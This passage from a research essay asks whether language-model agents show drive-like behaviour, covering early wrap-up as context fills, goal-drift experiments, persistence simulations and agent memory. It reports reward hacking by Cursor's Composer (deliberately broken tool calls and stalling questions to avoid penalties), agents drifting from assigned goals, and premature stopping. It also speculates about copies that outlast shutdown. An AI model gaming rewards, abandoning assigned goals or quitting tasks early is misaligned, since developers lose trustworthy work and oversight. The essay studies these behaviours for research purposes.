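Training can improve these judgments. Imitating example answers raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 25.5% to about 90% at judging whether a task was still feasible. RL then improved its estimates of how many more tokens it would need on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, but RL without the imitation stage failed completely. Lin and colleagues trained the model directly on estimating budgets, so they didn't test whether ordinary task rewards would teach this skill. Ending an attempt as soon as a model declared it impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed attempts and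 lowered the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

### Fatigue as a signal of opportunity cost

People also slow down and give up during long tasks. In *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013) argued that this happens because people have other uses for their attention, not because a store of mental energy runs low. Attention and working memory can serve only a few purposes at a time, so using them for one task means giving up another. On this account, the feeling of effort reflects the value of the best alternative and pushes a person to switch. Someone might stay with a task that brings 5 units of benefit a minute while the next-best activity would bring 3, but feel like stopping once the task brings only 2. This explains why tired people often recover when someone offers them money, which would be odd if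 their mental energy had run out.

*The temporal dynamics of opportunity costs* (Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that fatigue reflects the value of pausing for internal computation, such as going back over past experience to make better decisions later. It suggests that boredom reflects the value of exploring the outside world.

| | Human fatigue, on these theories | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
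|---|---|---|
| What continuing costs | The chance to use the same mind for something else | Room for later steps of the same task |
| What the response follows | The value of the alternatives | The believed space left |
| Whether a store runs out | Not necessarily | Yes, the window fills up |
| Effect of encouragement | Pay often restores performance | Reminders helped when Cognition repeated them |
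| Effect of a break | Rest helps | A summary of earlier work was not enough, but a fresh start was |
| What happens instead of the task | Rest, reflection or another activity | Notes, summaries and a quick finish |

Kurzban and colleagues reject the theory that mental effort depletes a limited resource in people. That theory fits a model's situation better than their own opportunity-cost theory does, because a context window does run out. A length penalty is closer to an opportunity cost, but the model has no other task waiting, so the cost is the developer's, who could have used the computing time for something else.

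Sonnet 4.5's notes are the closest match to the theory of Agrawal and colleagues, since writing them diverts effort from the present task to help with later work. The model wrote more notes as its context window filled, and sometimes spent more tokens on summaries than on the problem. But the notes often left out important details, and Devin performed worse when Cognition relied on them instead of its own memory system.

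The row on the effect of a break is the most puzzling. Summarizing the earlier conversation frees up space, which should stop the fatigue-like behaviour if the model responds only to the space left. Anthropic found that this wasn't enough for Sonnet 4.5, and its engineers had to clear the context window and start a new agent with a written handover. Perhaps the summary still contained signs of a long job nearing its end, or the model's remarks about running out of space.

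### A rule about limits or a need for room

Of the five tests, Sonnet 4.5 does best on varied deprivation. It wrote more notes and used its tools more cautiously when it believed it had less context left, and it worked normally when it believed it had plenty. Either a signal of need or a learned rule to finish when few tokens remain would produce this behaviour.

The evidence is mixed on whether models still stop early when doing so is no longer useful. In 2025 Anthropic suggested telling the model that software would automatically shorten its context, so it should never stop early to save tokens. Cognition's experience suggests that such reminders don't always work, which is what one would expect if stopping early were a habit or a drive. But a planner that underestimated its remaining context, or had no reason to trust the reminder, would also stop early. A fairer test would first summarize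 the model's context several times without harming its work, so that the model could see that reaching the limit didn't end the task.

A hungry animal tries to get food. A model that needed room could clear out old tool results, pass work to other agents or ask for a bigger window. Sonnet 4.5 mostly finished sooner, which reduces its use of tokens but doesn't get it any more. Saving notes to files comes closer to a new route, since files can hold what the window can't. But Anthropic released a memory tool based on files along with the model, so the model had quite possibly practised this in training. (In *Instrumental Choices*, agents that ran short of cloud credits could take another team's, and they mostly didn't.)

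The reports provide little evidence about new tasks, because nearly all of them concern programming and every task uses the same kind of context window. Evidence would be stronger if the model also rushed when a cash budget or a deadline was running out. The best candidate for an internal state behind the rushing is the same model's "desperate" signal, but Sofroniew and colleagues didn't test its effect on token use.

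The simplest explanation for these results is that the model learned a rule about limits. The behaviour stopped when the model believed it had more tokens left, and the model made little effort to get more. Researchers could test this explanation by showing the model token counts that are too low or too high. If the rule is tied to the displayed count, the model should rush when that count is low and work normally when it is high, whatever the true count. If the model also sought more tokens after learning that reaching the limit was harmless, the case that it has a drive-like need for them would be much stronger.

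### Later models

The behaviour soon became much rarer. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that when its engineers ran Claude Opus 4.5 with the same software they had used for Sonnet 4.5, the agent no longer wrapped up its work early, and they no longer needed to restart it with an empty context window. An earlier Anthropic post says only that Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behaviour. Since the software was the same, the difference seems to come from the model.

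But Opus 4.5 may also have been reading different text from Sonnet 4.5. The engineers kept their software the same, but the token counts come from Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's documentation says that Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 receive the counts, while Opus 4.7 and later Opus models do not. It doesn't say whether Opus 4.5 does. If Opus 4.5 received no counts, it may have kept working because it had no warning that space was running out. Anthropic could test this by giving Opus 4.5 the counts and withholding them from Sonnet 4.5.

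The behaviour of a 2026 model supports the idea that the count matters. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says that in rare cases, during very long sessions, the model suggests starting a new session, offers to summarize and hand over, or trims its own work, mostly when a developer's software displays a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic advises developers to hide the countdown or, if they can't, to tell the model that it has plenty of room. Later training may therefore have weakened the response without removing it, and hiding the countdown would make the remaining response harder to observe.

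Larger windows also make the problem harder to observe. Sonnet 4.6 still receives the counts, but its window is five times the size of Sonnet 4.5's, so a job that would nearly fill the older model's window leaves most of the newer model's free.

Some early stopping is unrelated to the context window. Late in a long session, Fable 5 sometimes ends a turn by stating its next step without taking it, which Anthropic treats as a separate problem. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists "early stopping in long agent prompts" among the differences between Haiku 5.5 and Haiku 4.5. Haiku 5.5 doesn't receive the automatic token counts, so they can't be causing its early stopping.

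In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), a Cognition research executive says that he told Fable 5 not to stop until he woke up, and that it worked for eight hours overnight and made real progress. He says earlier agents had stayed on task for an hour at most. The account is a customer story on Anthropic's own site and doesn't mention context limits, so it shows that a newer model can keep going for hours but doesn't explain why.

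Anthropic meanwhile lets developers ask models to wind down their work. Its *Task budgets* describes an optional countdown for a whole task, which newer models use to set priorities and to finish with a summary or progress report before the budget runs out. The model also thinks less as the budget shrinks. The limit is advisory, and the model may exceed it to complete an action that would be disruptive to interrupt.

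A developer can also test how lasting the effect is by raising this budget partway through a task. If the model resumes the checks it had begun to skip, the displayed count was setting its pace. If it keeps rushing even though the display shows ample tokens, something other than the current count is causing it, possibly text from earlier in the session.

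## Whether drives require memory and continuous operation

One argument against drives in language-model agents is that a drive grows with a need, and a need takes time to build up. An animal that goes to sleep hungry wakes up hungrier. Most language-model agents start each task with an empty context window and a fresh budget, so they can't carry a shortage from one task into the next.

But a newborn baby searches for milk without remembering any earlier meal. A network's weights could play the same role as the baby's inborn wiring, since they don't change between tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to finish tasks early, for example, could appear in any new session.

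However, the baby's body keeps using up energy between feeds. The baby may also need some experience of eating while hungry, like the rat pups that Burton and Balleine discuss. The example shows that a drive doesn't require memories of past meals, but it may still require some continuing state.

The two sides are talking about different things, which a formula can separate. An agent picks its action $a_t$ from

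$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid o_t, m_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $o_t$ for what it observes now, and $m_t$ for anything left over from earlier, such as a fuel level, a file of notes or the conversation so far. A lasting disposition is a tendency in $\theta$. A lasting state is an $m$ that survives the end of a task.

Suppose the delivery vehicle has learned to look for fuel whenever its tank falls below half, and each trip uses 30% of a tank. If its owner fills the tank before every trip, the level never drops below 70% and the vehicle never looks for fuel. If the owner stops refilling it, the level falls to 40% on the second trip and the vehicle starts looking. The weights are the same in both cases, so a reset, such as refilling the tank, can hide a disposition without removing it. The short tests in *Instrumental Choices* could have missed a drive for this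 reason.

Drives are also harder to identify when state carries over between jobs. If leftover credits roll over to the next job, an experimenter can make them useless only by ending the whole series of jobs.

### What can survive the end of a task

Developers have several ways to carry something over. An agent can write notes to files and read them in a later session. A memory system can store facts and add the relevant ones to a later prompt. When a context window fills up, software can replace the older text with a summary. Developers can also keep training the model after release, which changes its weights. These methods differ in what they could carry:

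| | A goal | A resource balance | A changed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and files | Yes, if a later session reads and follows them | Yes, if the agent keeps the figure up to date | Only as text that the same model interprets |
| Retrieved memories | Only when the system finds the right entry | Unreliably, since an old figure may come back | Only as text, such as a list of preferences |
| Summaries of earlier context | Usually, though limits on the goal can drop out | Roughly | Only as an account of past choices, which the model may continue |
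| Weight updates | As a general tendency more than a particular assignment | Poorly, since a balance changes faster than training can follow | Yes |

Storing information doesn't ensure that an agent will act on it. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that identify a requirement and later violate it, or that retry a command that has already failed. The paper uses the term "behavioral state decay" for this pattern, in which information stops influencing what the agent does even though it may still be in the context window.

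The proposed remedy is a second model that monitors the agent and records facts, failed attempts and unfinished work. At regular intervals, it either inserts a short reminder or does nothing. When Claude Opus 4.6 monitored Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet's success rate on a set of command-line tasks rose from 37.6% to 45.9%. When Opus 4.6 filled both roles, its success rate rose by only 2.4 percentage points. Selective reminders worked better than showing the agent the whole record or reminding it at every interval.

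A low balance recorded in a file affects an agent only if something brings it to the agent's attention at the right moment, whereas hunger interrupts whatever an animal is doing. Adding well-timed reminders would bring the file closer to hunger, but the developers would then have built in much of the drive themselves.

### Ten days on written notes

In 2026, researchers at Salesforce ran an agent on a single project for ten days, with a person checking in once a day. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent reproduced a published finding that an RL policy collapses when it trains on attempts by too old a version of itself, and that a correction to the training method prevents this.

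The agent couldn't rely on its context window to remember the project, so it kept its plan, its open questions and the person's earlier decisions in files. A timer started each work cycle, in which the agent read the files, decided what to do, acted, updated the files and chose how long to sleep. It went through 211 cycles and 47 context resets. Each experiment had a card with a resource cap and a rule for when to stop. The project used 2,215 of its 3,000 permitted GPU hours.

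The model's weights never changed, but what the agent wrote early on affected what it did later. For example, it delegated some jobs to worker agents, and one of them stopped watching its job before it finished, which risked leaving a machine idle. After that, every worker's instructions included a rule against stopping early. The mistake happened again, so the rule was replaced with a software check that prevented workers from finishing while their jobs were still running, and the mistake didn't recur.

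The written rule wasn't enough in this case, and the check that worked constrained the workers without changing what they sought. Other notes were more effective on their own. For example, the person's answers became standing decisions that the agent read at the start of each cycle, so it could keep working while the person was away.

The project gave the agent a persistent state that included a goal and a budget, but it provides little evidence that the agent had a persistent motivation. A timer kept the agent running, and the same model with empty files would presumably have had no information about the project. Nijkamp and colleagues call the campaign an existence proof rather than a benchmark. They ran it once and did not compare the agent with one that lacked the notes.

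### When a temporary goal sticks

An agent's record of its own work can also change the goal it pursues, which researchers call goal drift. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a simulated investment fund. In the main experiment, the agent's overall goal was to reduce the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Its instructions told it to pursue profit first, as a step towards that goal, and to switch back once it had met a set target. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 trading quarters, and the researchers then observed the agent for ten more quarters.

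Researchers tested whether an agent would adopt a temporary means as a permanent goal, which they call intrinsification. This resembles the claim that training turns useful means into lasting motivations, except that here any change happens within one conversation and does not alter the model's weights.

One of their scores measures drift through action, as

$$\text{drift} = \phi_b - \phi_e$$

Here $\phi_e$ is the share of the available money that the agent puts into low-emission stocks after the profit phase, and $\phi_b$ is the share it invests this way in an undisturbed run. If the shares are 60% and 80%, the drift is 0.2. Negative values count as zero. A second score measures drift through inaction, which means failing to sell the profitable but polluting stocks left over from the profit phase.

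The four models, all from 2024, drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for drift through action in all 240 runs. But after 64 quarters of seeking profit, with emails and news stories urging it to continue, it scored 0.72 for drift through inaction, buying the right stocks but keeping many of the wrong ones.

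The most informative test erased the conversation at the end of the profit phase but kept the instructions and the portfolio. With the conversation gone, drift no longer increased with the length of the profit phase. This effect therefore depended on the text of the conversation, and neither the model's weights nor the size of the portfolio could explain it.

Repetition seems to be the main cause of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's earlier replies with random characters, drift increased with the number of these replies, as if the models were copying earlier patterns. The researchers treat this as suggestive, because most of the correlations with the models' original drift weren't statistically significant. If they are right, the drift is more like a habit than a drive, though it disappears when someone clears the conversation.

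Newer models resist this kind of pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave several such models the goal of making a profit and sent them messages urging environmental action. Over 30 quarters, every model except GPT-4o mini stuck almost entirely to its goal.

The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini partway through a run in which it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning kept drifting, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder version, GPT-4o mini had first pursued a temporary goal for 32 quarters, and only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered within ten quarters of taking over. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the old stocks.

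A model's own record can have the same effect. In another experiment, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and the researchers then edited its original instructions to favour low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently failed to adopt the new goal. With extended reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 usually switched.

These results mean that an agent with a long memory may keep pursuing an old goal because of text that a different model wrote, so its persistence is not necessarily evidence of a drive it learned in training. The effect also depends on the task. Most of the models recovered much better when Menon and colleagues used a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put patients in order.

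The weights still affect which way an agent drifts. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents increasingly broke their instructions over time when text in their environment appealed to a safety-related value, such as putting security before convenience. GPT-5 mini drifted most strongly towards such values, whereas Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy. In these cases, a lasting disposition seems to determine which parts of a persistent state can change the agent's behaviour.

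### Selection by persistence

*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) proposes giving agents a drive that carries over by design. An added component would decide whether an agent should continue, stop or change course, while a language model would work out how. The single-author preprint tests only a very small version of this component, with no language model attached.

In the simulation, a controller with 20 adjustable numbers steers a body around a virtual dish that contains food. The controller has a limited lifetime, which runs down twenty times more slowly near the food. When it expires, a mutated copy of a randomly chosen living controller takes over the same body, with its position and speed unchanged. If a controller would last for a time $L$ away from food, and it spends a share $p$ of its time near food, its lifetime is

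$$T = \frac{L}{1 - 0.95p}$$

A controller that spends half its time near food lasts about 1.9 times as long as one that never finds any. One that spends 90% of its time near food lasts about 6.9 times as long as the one that never finds any, which gives it far more chances to leave copies of itself.

This is selection by persistence. Unlike a policy in RL training, a controller doesn't change during its life and receives no feedback on how well it is doing. Controllers that keep the body near food stay in the population longer and leave more copies, while the others disappear. Singh and colleagues' search for good reward functions also discarded poor candidates, but only after the researchers had scored each agent over its whole life.

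Shkolnikov concedes that persistence still acts as a fitness criterion for the population. The experimenter also decided that food would prolong a controller's life, much as the designers of homeostatic agents chose the set points.

An automatic force already pushed the body roughly towards the food, and the controllers were supposed to improve on this by using their sensors. Selection first favoured an unintended strategy, a nearly constant backward push. This kept the body so slow that its heading stopped updating, and it settled just inside the feeding zone. A hand-built controller that steered by its sensors did better, but the backward push was an easier solution and worked well enough to spread.

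When the automatic force became less reliable, the controllers began to use their sensors. In three runs, they spent 68%, 74% and 86% of their time near food, compared with 40.5% for the best constant push. The experimenter then swapped the left and right food signals. Controllers that could no longer mutate steered the wrong way and spent less than 1% of their time near food, while populations that still produced mutated copies recovered in all three runs.

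Shkolnikov's experiment shows that useful behaviour can arise and adapt without a reward for the task, but it doesn't show anything close to hunger. The controllers can't sense how much of their lifetime is left, so they can't seek food more urgently as that time runs out. No single controller adapted to the swapped signals either, and the recovery came from new controllers replacing old ones. Shkolnikov also acknowledges that the experiment didn't test whether a drive could persist from one task to the next, which is the main point of the proposal.

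### Learning after release

Current products mostly carry over text between conversations. According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, ChatGPT can keep details that users ask it to remember and can draw on their past chats, but it doesn't remember every detail of them. Users can turn both features off. OpenAI also warns that deleting a chat may not delete a memory that came from it.

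Anthropic's service for developers who build agents works similarly. It stores memories as files that developers can export and edit, and agents can share what they have learned, according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*. In May 2026 the company added "dreaming", which Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions, extracts patterns and curates the stored memories. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) adds that it is meant to help agents identify recurring mistakes. These products could preserve a goal or a record of spending, but an agent in a later session still has to read the text and act on it.

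A few systems also change the model's weights. The software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that this can produce a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison test, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%.

Composer also learned two behaviors that Cursor didn't want. Cursor had been discarding attempts that contained a broken tool call, so the model began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. It also began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected both by changing how it handled reward. These behaviors show that a model's dispositions can change after release, so a test for drives at release may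 soon be out of date, though neither behavior involves hoarding.

Models may eventually make such changes themselves. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them and raised its accuracy on maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But each session started from the original weights, so the improvements didn't accumulate.

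If changes did accumulate, continual learning could favor changes that tend to persist, as well as those that earn reward. For example, suppose each clean-up of an agent's memory removes 10% of ordinary notes but only 1% of those marked as essential. After 50 clean-ups, about 0.5% of the ordinary notes would be left, compared with 61% of the marked ones. If agents can mark their own notes, a marked note could outlast more useful ones even though the agent was never rewarded for keeping it.

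The same could happen with whole agents. If operators copy the memories of whichever agents have been running longest, they may spread whatever kept those agents running, which might be good work or a habit of always leaving something unfinished. The habit would spread even if no agent valued its own survival. This is speculation, and Shkolnikov lists copies that keep running after a shutdown among the risks the experiment didn't test.

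If a tendency recorded in a note reaches the model's weights, it will remain after operators delete the note. Training on stored memories is one way this could happen. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* says the company may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if users leave a setting on, though by default it doesn't train on content from business and education customers. One person's memories would probably have little effect on a model trained on so much other data, but a pattern common to many people's memories could have more.
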